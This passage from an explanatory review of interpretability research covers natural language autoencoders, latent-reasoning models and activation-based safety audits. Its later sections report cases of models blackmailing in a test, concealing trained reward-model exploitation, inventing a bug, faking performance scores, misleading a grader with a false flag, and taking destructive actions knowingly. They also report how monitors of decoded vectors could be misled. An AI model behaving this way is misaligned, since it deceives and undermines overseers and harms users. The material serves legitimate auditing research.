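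An NLA could also get a good score with useless prose if the verbalizer developed a hidden code, in which word choices or sentence order convey information to the reconstructor that a person wouldn't notice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the prose, shuffling its bullet points and translating it into French. These changes should break a code that depends on exact wording or order, but they lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Summarising the prose or removing its contradictions lowered the FVE substantially, but both also remove content, so this isn't clear evidence of a code.

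These tests can miss a false detail that carries real information, because no paraphrase would remove that information. For example, a mistaken mention of "marbles" survives translation into French and still lets the reconstructor infer that the text is about countable objects. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also think hidden codes would probably appear if researchers trained an NLA for long enough.

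The other shortcut is to copy out the original text, so the reconstructor could compute nearly the same activation by processing it. A complete copy usually isn't possible, because descriptions are shorter than 500 tokens and most training passages are longer, but partial copying does happen. Bazzani and Mossing built an NLA that receives activations from twelve neighbouring positions, and its longest verbatim quotations averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for an ordinary NLA. They also trained a reconstructor on the last twelve tokens of the text instead of a description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the twelve-position NLA, so a large part of a good score can come from knowing the most recent words.

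The reward doesn't depend on style either, and the quality of the writing declined steadily during training. This may be partly because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues originally based the reward on the logarithm of the error. In informal tests without the logarithm, the prose was clearly better at the same FVE, although training took longer.

### False details

NLAs often confabulate. The prose for the carrot couplet included a quoted introduction, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet," that wasn't in the prompt. To study such errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary texts and had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the prose into claims and check each one against the text.

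Claims about the theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the prose named a chronicle of the Joseon dynasty that the passage didn't mention. Most of the false claims were related to the text in this way. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as FVE improved.

The researchers also looked for ways to tell true claims from false ones. They ran the NLA at the last ten positions of each text and found that claims appearing at several positions were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim from the prose increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one. Both patterns hold on average, but the second is too noisy to show whether a particular claim is true.

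Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the prose for its themes, give more weight to details that recur across positions, and check factual claims against the original text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, adds that the researchers try to confirm findings by an independent method before fully trusting them. Independent confirmation is the most important of these practices, because the original text can show whether a passage mentions a chronicle but not whether the model suspected a trick. The tests of themes and repetition used only claims about the text, and no one knows whether the same patterns hold for claims about the model's reasoning. Repetition is also weaker evidence than it may seem, since neighbouring activations have much in common and could lead the verbalizer to repeat a mistake.

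The prose can omit information that the vector contains. Chalnev gave the target model multiplication problems and translated the activation just before the answer into prose. For two-digit answers, the prose never contained the exact number in 50 attempts. A linear probe on activations from the same position identified the first digit every time, so the activations contained at least that part of the answer. Chalnev's probes also outperformed the prose on every classification task, for example by 88.5% to 72.5% at judging whether a film review was positive.

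Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce confabulation directly. For the last 50 steps of training, they had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the prose with the text and with likely continuations of it, then reward true claims and penalise false ones. The share of accurate claims rose substantially, but the verbalizer became somewhat less sensitive to concepts the researchers had injected. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the verbalizer avoided errors by writing vague descriptions. It reduced one description of a notice about a Korean language programme to an "academic event or presentation" with some Korean connection.

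### Layers and cost

An NLA can miss something because it reads the wrong layer. In one of Anthropic's auditing experiments, an NLA reading a layer just below the middle of the model produced terms for the hidden motive behind the model's odd behaviour, while one reading a layer two thirds of the way up mentioned only the individual habits.

Bazzani and Mossing found a similar effect in Qwen3-8B models that each concealed a secret word. For six of the words, an NLA trained on layer 24 was better at naming the word when given an activation from an earlier layer. They then built a version that receives layers 8 to 35 together but still reconstructs only layer 24. It was better than the original at finding those secret words and at detecting concepts injected in layer 12, and did about as well or better on the other tests. So if a description of a single layer leaves something out, that is little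 evidence that it is missing from the rest of the model.

Running an NLA on every position also takes a lot of computation. At about 500 tokens per description, describing a single layer across a 10,000-token conversation takes about five million tokens of output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover longer transcripts in full. The reinforcement learning for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors and raised FVE from 0.38 to 0.71.

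To run the NLA fewer times, Bazzani and Mossing average the activations over a stretch of text and have the NLA describe the average. Whether this works depends on how the information is distributed. The secret word appeared in the NLA's descriptions mainly at the start of the assistant's turn, so averaging over more positions diluted it. Averaging helped when Qwen3-8B had invented a fact because a tool was broken. Signs of the invention were about equally likely at any position in the invented text, and averaging made them easier to detect until the stretch grew longer than that text. Researchers looking for a brief signal still need to read single positions, and can choose them using patching or a lens that takes less compute.

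### Turning a verbalizer into an oracle

Bauer and colleagues expect a verbalizer to make a good starting point for an activation oracle, because it has already learned to interpret activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by taking the Opus 4.6 verbalizer at four stages of its training and training each version further on the LatentQA questions. All four made better oracles than a copy of Opus 4.6 trained only on the questions.

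But more reinforcement learning didn't consistently help, and the version taken right after the warm start sometimes did better than later ones. Preparing the model with a simple form of context prediction was often just as good and took less computation, but with too much of this preparation, the model sometimes ignored the question and kept reproducing tokens.

All of these oracles were sensitive to wording, and rephrasing a question could change a score by 10 percentage points. They also confidently made up answers. For example, when the researchers asked one why the assistant had responded as it did to a request about bypassing electronic locks, it gave an explanation about memorable brand names. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find such errors harder to spot than an NLA's errors, because an oracle can build a plausible answer around the question. They don't currently recommend NLA training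 as the most practical way to make an oracle.

### Tests on open models

Anthropic released NLAs for four open models (Qwen2.5-7B, two sizes of Gemma 3, and Llama-3.3-70B). Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues at the University of Southern Denmark tested all four in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). They first checked whether arithmetic on activations changes the prose in the expected way. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" should produce a description that mentions "queen".

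Across about 30,000 such combinations, a single description contained the expected word 80 to 87% of the time when the activations came from the words' own positions. The descriptions almost never mentioned the subtracted word. To check whether the expected word was just an association with one of the added words, the team also looked at cases where the vector for "woman", or its equivalent, never produced "queen" by itself. The combined vector still produced the expected word in 77 to 82% of descriptions. The verbalizers therefore respond consistently to a vector's direction, even for vectors unlike any in their training.

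The team then used this property to compare models. They took versions of the four models that had each learned to conceal a secret word, and subtracted the original model's activation from each version's activation at the same position. The verbalizer's description of the difference contained the secret word for most of the versions. The most informative positions came before the user's message, where both models had processed identical text, so the verbalizer couldn't have inferred the word from the text. On models trained to give harmful advice, the NLAs did worse than the best existing methods for comparing models but better than a baseline without access to activations.

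Bazzani and Mossing, who worked with Anthropic, used the NLA's descriptions to look for information that a model represents but can't readily report. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, or an essay writer's native language. With nearly all of 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it received the descriptions than when it received the text. This is good evidence that the descriptions contain useful information, though the verbalizer may have made part of the inference. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so the text also contains clues that a more capable model can use.

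Longer training didn't always make the prose more useful. Every score in Bazzani and Mossing's tests rose during the first 100 of 500 steps. After that, the NLAs got worse at identifying a book's period and at naming a plausible method behind a mathematical answer, while the reconstructions continued to improve. The verbalizer may have replaced this information with details more useful to the reconstructor. A researcher who chose the version with the highest FVE could therefore get a worse tool.

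Explaining behaviour is even harder. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected unexpected behaviour from real conversations and edited the prompts to find its causes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function whose inputs were named "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in one of 30 attempts.

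They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Opus received the transcript and could make up to five requests for NLA descriptions, each covering up to 32 positions. Its predictions were no better than when it had only the transcript. Activation oracles and sparse autoencoders didn't help either, so the problem isn't specific to NLAs. The descriptions changed some predictions, but they misled Opus or left out the relevant information often enough to cancel the gains.

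The prose usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit changed and the behaviour in question, but it almost never connected them. It explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. In the tool case, too, the prose contained the number 491 and some hints about where it came from, but the researchers needed an attribution graph to show that the answer depended on that number.

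## Reading models that reason in vectors instead of words

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers call this text a chain of thought. Each written step gives the model another pass through all its layers and gives people something to read. In latent reasoning, the model gets the extra passes without writing any text. It feeds the vector from the top of its layers back in as the next input instead of turning it into a token. Researchers can then follow the steps only by decoding the vectors.

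### Coconut and CODI

At Meta, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". Write hᵢ for the rescaled residual stream after the last layer at position i, and e for the embedding of a token:

written reasoning: inputᵢ₊₁ = e(token chosen from hᵢ)

Coconut: inputᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ

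A marker after the question switches the model to reasoning in vectors, and another marker switches it back to words after a fixed number of steps. In GPT-2 small, each vector has 768 numbers, while a token is one choice from about 50,000. The vector steps don't use random sampling, so researchers with the question and the weights can recompute every vector.

Training starts from written solutions. At each stage, the software removes one more step from the beginning of the solution and puts one or two vectors in its place. Training penalizes only errors in the remaining text, so the vectors have to help the model predict that text but don't have to encode the steps they replaced. On GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-2 scored 34.1% with this gradual replacement, but only 14.4% when Hao and colleagues trained it on vectors alone from the start. A model trained to reason in words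 scored 42.9%, and one trained to answer directly scored 16.5%.

CODI, a 2025 design, trains one model to solve the same problems both in words and in vectors. Training pushes the activation just before the answer in vector mode towards the activation at the same place in written mode (Liang and Pan, 2026, *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*). CODI also passes each vector through a small trained network before feeding it back into the model.

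### One calculation inside CODI

A group of interpretability researchers built a CODI model on Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, and gave it problems like this one: a team has 3 members and recruits 5 more, then each member recruits 2 people. How many are on the team? The solution takes three steps:

1. 3 + 5 = 8
2. 8 × 2 = 16
3. 8 + 16 = 24

The model had six latent vectors. The logit lens decoded the third as 8 and the fifth as 16, while the others were mostly uninterpretable. The answer, 24, didn't appear in any of the six, because the written solutions used in training left out the last step. Across 1,000 problems made from 20 templates, the two intermediate values had high probabilities even when the model then answered incorrectly.

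To check whether the model used these values, the researchers replaced one vector at a time with an average from other problems. Accuracy didn't change if those problems had the same intermediate value, but it fell noticeably if they had a different one and the replaced vector was the third or fifth. The researchers also tried to change the model's answer by swapping in a vector that stood for a different value. If the fifth vector stands for 20 instead of 16, for example, the model should answer 8 + 20 = 28. Such swaps produced the expected answer far more often than a random vector did, but still not very often. The question was unchanged and still implied the original answer.

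In another test, the researchers obscured the numbers in the question by averaging its activations over 50 versions with different numbers. The model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring the original latent vectors raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% for an intact question. Vectors from unrelated problems with the same two intermediate values worked equally well, so the model seems to use little from the vectors besides those values.

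The swaps make this the strongest evidence that researchers can read a latent calculation. But every problem had exactly two intermediate values, which made it easy to know what to look for. CODI also learned to write out solutions with the same weights, which may have led it to represent numbers in a form the logit lens can decode. A model trained only on whether its answers are correct might not represent them that way.

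### Longer calculations

Liang and Pan tested how far this step-by-step pattern extends. They trained a three-layer CODI model to start with the first number in a list, then repeatedly multiply by the next number and add 1, keeping only the remainder after division by 50. For the list 6, 9, 3, the first step gives 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, which leaves an intermediate value of 5, and the second step gives the answer, 5 × 3 + 1 = 16.

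On lists this short, the logit lens found the intermediate value at all six latent vectors, with average probabilities between 0.36 and 0.71. But patching showed that only the early vectors mattered to the answer. When Liang and Pan corrupted the middle number in the list, restoring the original activation at the first latent vector recovered about 80% of the answers, and restoring it at the second recovered about 70%. Restoring it at later vectors recovered none. The last number went directly to the answer's position through attention, without passing through the latent vectors.

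With one more step, the lens found both intermediate values. With four or more steps, it usually found only the last one or two. The arithmetic may allow the model to skip the earlier values. When the model works with remainders after division by 50, multiplying by 10 gives 30 whether the earlier value was 3 or 8, so the model doesn't have to distinguish them. When the researchers used a prime number instead of 50, multiplying by anything except zero kept different values distinct. Accuracy fell, and the intermediate values became hard to decode or disappeared. A latent vector therefore doesn't necessarily correspond to one step of the written solution.

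### Finding solutions without knowing where to look

Ordinary math problems vary in their number of steps and often have several valid solutions. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) searched for complete solutions in Coconut and CODI models built on GPT-2 small and Llama 3.2 1B. They listed the ten highest-ranked tokens at each latent vector, then worked backwards from the answer, checking that the numbers needed for each step appeared before that step's result.

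One problem asks how long Carmen spent on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. In the Coconut model based on GPT-2, the top-ranked numbers included 30, then 40, then 70, the same order as in the written solution.

Among correctly answered problems, the search found a valid solution in 93% of cases for this model and in 65 to 71% for the other three. In these searches, the starting numbers could come from the question. When they had to come from the vectors too, the success rate fell to 65% for the GPT-2 Coconut model and to between 8 and 17% for the others, whose vectors mostly contained results and not the numbers used to compute them. Among incorrectly answered problems, the search found a valid solution 24 to 36% of the time. To check whether ten tokens per vector would match almost anything, Dilgren and Wiegreffe also searched for five solutions to unrelated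 problems. They found at least one of the five in only 2 to 8% of cases.

That method needs a known solution. For cases without one, the researchers assumed that the highest-ranked integer at each vector was the result of a step, and listed the sums and products that could have produced it. They tested each candidate by changing a number in the question. If 30 comes from 10 × 3, changing the 3 to a 4 should change the reading to 40. They made three such changes per step on 460 problems whose numbers were all different and each one token long.

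When the GPT-2 Coconut model answered correctly, the method found a fully verified solution in 93% of cases if one successful change per step was enough, and in 67% if all three had to succeed. The rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for incorrect answers, so a missing solution could warn that an answer is wrong. The method worked much less well for Coconut on Llama 3.2 1B, where the rate was up to 49 points lower than on GPT-2. CODI's results were similar on both models.

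Changing a number in the question shows that a reading depends on the right numbers, but not that the answer depends on the vector, because the changed number also reaches the answer through the question's keys and values.

### Puzzles that models solve without the vectors

Hao and colleagues made a stronger claim about a set of logic puzzles called ProsQA. In a small example, Rex is a dax, every dax is both a wug and a zug, and every wug is a blicket. The task is to determine whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple. The real puzzles have many more branches, most of them dead ends. GPT-2 solved 97.0% of the puzzles with Coconut and 77.5% with written reasoning.

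To examine the vectors, Hao and colleagues made the model switch back to words early and measured the probability of each category it might name next. In one puzzle with four possible first moves, "lempus" had the highest probability after one vector, at 0.33. After two vectors, the model gave 0.87 to "rorpus", a category reachable from a different first move. They concluded that a vector can hold several paths at once and that the model drops the bad ones as it goes. They compared this to breadth-first search, which explores all options at one depth before moving deeper.

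Coconut's own results already gave reason to doubt that the vectors mattered much for the puzzles. A version with the same gradual training but ordinary learned "pause" tokens in place of the vectors solved 96.6% of them, and a version with neither vectors nor pause tokens solved 95.5%. The vectors did make a difference on GSM8k, where Coconut scored 34.1% and the pause-token version scored 24.1%.

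Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, removed the vectors from trained Coconut models and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers. GPT-2 solved 99.0% of the puzzles with or without the vectors, and the largest drop among four models was one percentage point. (An earlier version, *The Illusion of Superposition in Latent CoT via Soft Thinking*, gave 96.6% without vectors.) When they decoded the vectors, the final answer dominated from the first step, whereas in a model that reasoned in words, the correct next step dominated until the end. They conclude that Coconut finds the answer while processing the question and then copies it from vector to vector.

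Dilgren and Wiegreffe reached a similar result by ending the vector reasoning early. On ProsQA and an easier puzzle set, the models rarely needed any vectors to settle on their final answer, while models that reasoned in words needed 47 to 98% of their steps. They then trained models that could answer directly, reason in words, or reason in vectors, all with the same weights. In these models, Coconut's vectors gave no advantage over answering directly on the puzzles, and CODI's scores with vectors were within 0.4 points of its scores without them. The earlier advantage therefore came from training on written solutions rather than from computing with vectors.

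Some models do seem to produce vectors that hold several options. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained small models from scratch on a simplified version of the puzzles. Without the vectors, a two-layer model's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8%, and the readings gave substantial probability to other possible next steps as well as the correct one. But the training method was different. It used each vector in turn to predict the next category on the path, which encouraged the model to depend on the vectors.

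They also tested Soft Thinking, which needs no extra training and works on much larger models. It feeds the model an average of token embeddings, weighted by probability. If the model gives "dog" 40% and "puppy" 35%, the next input is 0.40 times the embedding of "dog" plus 0.35 times that of "puppy", and so on through the vocabulary. In QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, the mixtures were usually close to a single token, with an average entropy of 0.18 nats, about that of a 96 to 4 split between two tokens. Replacing a mixture with its most likely token barely changed the activations (the average cosine similarity between the original and new activations was 0.996), so the model wasn't carrying several options forward.

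### Comparing with models that lack the mechanism

In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) checked whether the patterns that researchers had attributed to latent reasoning also appear without it. One control model had Coconut's gradual training but used pause tokens instead of feeding vectors back into itself. Another kept the feedback but mixed up the training stages 30% of the time.

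The pause-token model reproduced the apparent breadth-first search, putting more probability on the right branch at each step. The model with mixed training had the feedback but showed the opposite pattern, with a high probability on the right branch at first that fell with depth. The feedback therefore doesn't explain the pattern, which contradicts Hao and colleagues' interpretation of it as a search through vectors.

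For arithmetic, Aswal and colleagues counted how often the logit lens found intermediate values. It found them more often overall in the pause-token model than in CODI on GPT-2. CODI's vectors alternated between results and other tokens, which earlier work had interpreted as alternating between storing and calculating. But models trained only on written reasoning showed similar alternation, and CODI did not show it on Llama 3.2 1B. The Llama result is hard to compare directly with the 3 + 5 example, which also came from a Llama-based CODI model, because the problems in that example all followed the same steps.

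The readings can still be correct even though intermediate values also appear in the pause-token model. A pause token gives the model an extra position to compute at, and the model may well store a result there. The comparison shows only that a readable value isn't evidence that each vector builds on the last.

Aswal and colleagues also removed the latent steps from their GPT-2 models at test time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

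| Model | Puzzles, with steps | Puzzles, without | GSM8k, with steps | GSM8k, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, mixed training | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Pause tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

The large drops on GSM8k probably exaggerate how much the vectors contribute. Coconut's 7.7% is well below the 16.5% that Hao and colleagues got from a GPT-2 trained to answer directly, so part of the drop may come from testing the model in a situation it didn't face late in training. The CODI study with the 3 + 5 problem avoided this issue by training one model to answer in all three ways. That model scored 36.7% directly, 41.6% with vectors and 42.1% with words, so the vectors added about 5 points. The model with mixed training did better without vectors, possibly because it had also practised writing out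 its steps and went back to doing so.

Patching gave clearer evidence for arithmetic. Aswal and colleagues ran a model on one problem and replaced the activations at all its latent positions with those from another problem. In CODI, this moved the output strongly towards the other problem's answer, on both GPT-2 and Llama. On the puzzles, it had no measurable effect. However, strengthening by up to 100 times the directions that most affect the prediction error changed some of GPT-2's puzzle answers, and did so more often than strengthening random directions. They therefore describe the influence of latent vectors as a matter of degree, although such large changes can push a model far outside its normal range.

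Swapping the vectors changes CODI's answers, so the evidence that it stores and uses intermediate values in arithmetic has held up for short calculations, but the evidence for breadth-first search in the puzzles has not.

### Would latent reasoning make models harder to oversee?

Written reasoning is a useful safety tool because people or other models can monitor it for signs of harmful intentions, even though it can misstate why a model gave an answer. With latent reasoning, a monitor would have to rely on decoded vectors. Aswal and colleagues warn that this could be worse than having no explanation, since the decoded content may look like a reason for the answer without having affected it. A monitor could then watch the wrong thing and miss the computation that leads to harm.

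Latent reasoning might also make a model's reasoning easier to read. Written reasoning may become less readable as developers train models harder, because its meaning could be spread over many tokens that no longer mean what they appear to. If a single vector held a whole step, researchers might find it easier to decode than a long passage of such text. Training on final answers might also distort the vectors less than it distorts written reasoning, because the vectors look so unlike the text a model produces for users. This argument is speculative, and one person who has made it thinks its main claim has about an 80% chance of being false.

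The experiments give this argument limited support. Dilgren and Wiegreffe recovered whole solutions from vectors, but they suspect that this worked because Coconut and CODI learned from written solutions, and that the logit lens could fail on models that learn latent reasoning in other ways. Liang and Pan's longer calculations also don't fit the idea of one complete step per vector. And an ordinary model already does most of its computation in activations that never become text. Researchers can apply their decoders to those activations and still have the written steps as a second source of evidence, which they lose when vectors replace the text.

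Latent reasoning also loses the transformer's parallel training, because each latent vector needs the top layer's output at the previous position. Training with six vectors therefore takes seven passes in sequence. Using more vectors doesn't reliably improve accuracy. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026), Coconut's accuracy stayed between 31 and 33% as the number of vectors rose from 6 to 21.

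The largest model trained with Coconut or CODI in any of these studies has 1.7 billion parameters. Soft Thinking was used on a much larger model, QwQ-32B, but it only changes the model's inputs and involves no training. None of the studies identifies a deployed frontier model that reasons this way. Outsiders can't rule out that one exists, since several leading developers don't publish how their models work internally.

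## Using readings in safety audits, and who gets to see them

Before releasing a model, developers put it in staged situations to see whether it does anything harmful. Good behaviour there is weaker evidence of safety if the model recognised the test, because it might act differently with real users. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that a scenario looks like a test, but they can also represent the suspicion without writing it down. Anthropic's researchers have decoded activations to look for unwritten suspicions and hidden motives.

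### Measuring unwritten suspicion

One of Anthropic's tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer named Kyle after learning that he is about to retire it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and wrote nothing about a test. But a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns an activation into prose, produced the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

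NLAs often make things up, so a single phrase is weak evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore measured how often such phrases appeared across many transcripts:

1. Choose 50 random tokens from the model's responses, leaving out tool calls.
2. Generate an NLA description of the activation at each one.
3. Have a language model judge whether each description refers to a test or benchmark.
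4. Count the whole transcript as aware if the judge flags any of the 50.

The judge had to distinguish descriptions that mention an evaluation from descriptions of the task alone. For example, "consistent with swebench task format" counted as mentioning an evaluation, but "methodically analyzing Django/sentry code" did not. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge on 97% of them.

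They applied this method to 16 evaluations, seven for harmful or dishonest behaviour and nine of ability. On ten of the 16, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware of being tested, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it might be in a test. Anthropic reports rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions during coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems. The rate was below 1% in ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to share their data for training. The method also flagged 2 of 50 internal coding sessions, both about designing evaluations.

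The researchers then made a steering vector to raise and lower the model's suspicion, by subtracting activations on a neutral prompt from activations on a prompt that announced a test. Adding the vector raised the measured rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate. This shows that an NLA can detect a representation of suspicion when one is present, but not how often one is present without steering.

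They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look like ordinary use. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted help identifying it. The measured rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

### Fifty chances for a false alarm

Counting a transcript as aware after a single flag makes the result very sensitive to errors. If each reading has a probability e of a false flag, and the errors are independent, the chance of wrongly flagging a transcript is

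1 − (1 − e)⁵⁰

With an error rate of 0.1% per reading, an audit would flag 4.9% of transcripts where there is no suspicion in the model to detect. With a rate of 1%, it would flag 39.5%. Errors within one transcript probably cluster because the readings share a topic, so an audit with the same error rate would flag fewer transcripts than these figures suggest.

The 97% agreement with human graders is not reassuring by itself, because if the judge wrongly flagged 3% of readings, 78% of clean transcripts would count as aware. The coding sessions suggest a much lower error rate, since 4% of transcripts corresponds to about 0.08% of readings. But that 4% is only 2 transcripts out of 50, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. A rate just above 5% on an evaluation is hard to distinguish from the rate in ordinary coding, while the 26% on SWE-bench Verified is much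 harder to explain as noise.

Random sampling can also miss a model's suspicion that it is being tested. If only 1% of a response's tokens carry a detectable sign, 50 random picks miss all of them in 60.5% of transcripts. On the blackmail test, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than contained written suspicion. This was the only evaluation where the model wrote about being tested in more than 5% of transcripts. The responses were thousands of tokens long, and the written suspicion was a small part of each. But sampling doesn't fully explain the result, because the NLA descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it either. A low NLA rate on another evaluation is therefore weak evidence that the model suspected nothing.

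Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule arbitrary and use the rates only to compare evaluations or conditions. Such comparisons require the same number of readings per transcript. If each reading had a 0.1% chance of error, going from 50 readings to 100 would nearly double the false alarm rate, to 9.5%.

A simpler approach would be to ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see two drawbacks. The model could combine clues it hadn't put together while responding, and a deceptive model could lie.

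### The auditing contest

Researchers had earlier trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit the errors of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. They first trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this.

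Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate this model. To win, the agent had to establish that the model knew about reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon, rather than just list the model's odd habits.

According to Anthropic, agents without access to the training data won 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA over the response and found a description such as "known reward model biases". Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them. The researchers had trained both tools on generic text, whereas agents in an earlier study succeeded with an SAE trained on the model's own data, including the invented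 documents.

The results were less clear-cut when agents could search the training data. NLAs helped agents that could search all of it. But agents that could search only the first-stage data, which contained the invented documents, did better than agents with all the data. They searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately, so an NLA gave them no advantage. Agents with all the data expected the problem to come from the later training and mostly searched there. SAEs didn't reliably help in any condition, and NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits agents found.

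The NLA started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights also contained the fictional study. When the NLA named the study, some of that information may have come from its own weights instead of the activation. This doesn't matter for winning the contest, but it makes the result weaker evidence about what the activations contained. The researchers also chose a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias, which an auditor of an unfamiliar model couldn't do.

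Even with these advantages, more than 80% of the audits failed. If each audit had an independent 13% chance of success, running ten would produce at least one success 75% of the time, but the auditor would still have to recognise which report was right.

In real audits, NLAs have produced leads that researchers could check. In one case, an NLA's prose suggested that Opus 4.6 took some English-speaking users for Russians. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected a fault in the training data, and they found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response was still in the original language. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a script, but it used one and added the line "No_macro_used=True". The NLA's prose described the line as a way to mislead the grader, an intention the model's own text never mentioned.

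### Audits with the J-lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports similar audits with the J-lens, which lists the words an activation makes a model more likely to say. In a version of the blackmail test, the lens gave "leverage" and "scandal" when Claude Sonnet 4.5 read an executive's emails about an affair. It gave "threat" and "survival" when the model read that it would be shut down. The lens had already given "fake" and "fictional" near the start of the prompt.

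Gurnee and colleagues tested whether these last two words, and others like them, affected the model's decision. They erased the J-lens directions for words such as "fake", "fictional", "scenario" and "simulation", and ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each. The share of responses that mentioned a test fell from 71% to 3%. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0.

The model still refused in 93% of runs, usually on ethical grounds, so its good behaviour did not depend entirely on recognising the test. Erasing directions also disturbs the model, and erasing the same number of unrelated words would help separate that disturbance from the loss of suspicion. Still, the result gives developers a reason not to treat zero blackmail attempts in 180 ordinary runs as proof that a model would never try it.

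Other cases involve dishonesty that was hard to see in the text at the time. When Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in an operating system's code, it turned to inventing one. The J-lens gave "panic" at the comma where the model changed course and "fake" at the word "add", before any word in its text suggested deception. In another session, the model edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system. The readings included "realistic" in the sentence where it decided to make the edit, and "manipulation" as it typed the false values.

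In a case much like the rigged sum described earlier, the model replaced a tool's wrong answer without saying so. The J-lens gave "hiding" before the wrong answer arrived. Gurnee and colleagues think the word reflects the system prompt, which had described tool calls as private, rather than a plan to deceive the user.

The J-lens also revealed signs of misbehaviour that researchers had trained into models. When a model trained to cheat on coding tasks received ordinary coding requests, words such as "secretly" and "fraud" appeared in the readings at the start of its answers. An unmodified model's readings contained almost no such words. For a model trained to exploit reward-model biases, as in the auditing contest, "reward" and "bias" appeared even when the user asked for 17 times 23. But the researchers chose which words to count knowing what they had trained into each model. An auditor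 would have to notice "reward" among 25 words at one position without knowing to look for it.

To compare the J-lens with NLAs, the team looked at about 94,000 positions where Opus 4.6 began a turn in audit transcripts. NLAs had flagged 198 of them as showing awareness of being evaluated that the model did not put in writing. The J-lens score was the average strength of "fictional" and "simulation" minus that of 100 unrelated words. This score distinguished flagged from unflagged positions with an AUC of 0.853 (0.5 would be chance).

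That is good agreement between two quite different methods, but the score isn't accurate enough to pick out individual cases. A score with this AUC might catch 79% of the flagged positions while also selecting 25% of the others. Across all 94,000 positions, it would select about 23,600, and only about 156 of those, or one in 150, would be ones the NLA flagged. The score is more useful for averages. Its average fell on all eleven evaluations after the realistic rewrites, and the drop was statistically significant on eight.

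The researchers gave an auditing agent J-lens readings, NLA descriptions or SAE features and had it assess 18 claims about six transcripts. The J-lens agent did about as well as the NLA agent on four transcripts and worse on two. On the Russian case, it scored 6.0 out of 10, compared with the NLA agent's 9.9, because the lens gave no Russian-related words before the user mentioned vodka. The correct answers came from the NLA study, which gave the NLA agent an advantage. But in the Russian case, the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", which suggests that the lens missed something.

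### What system cards report

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model. In the card for Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic lists activation oracles, attribution graphs and SAE features among its investigative tools. The readings affected how Anthropic interpreted one result. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes the card as saying that the model wrote less often than Opus 4.5 about being tested, but that internal and external analysis suggested it could often recognise an evaluation without saying so. Judged by the text alone, the change would have looked like a plain improvement.

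The April 2026 cards for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 also include analyses of the models' activations. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, released in June, sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. This helps narrow down the cause, because a model that represents an action as wrong and takes it anyway needs a different remedy from one that doesn't recognise the problem.

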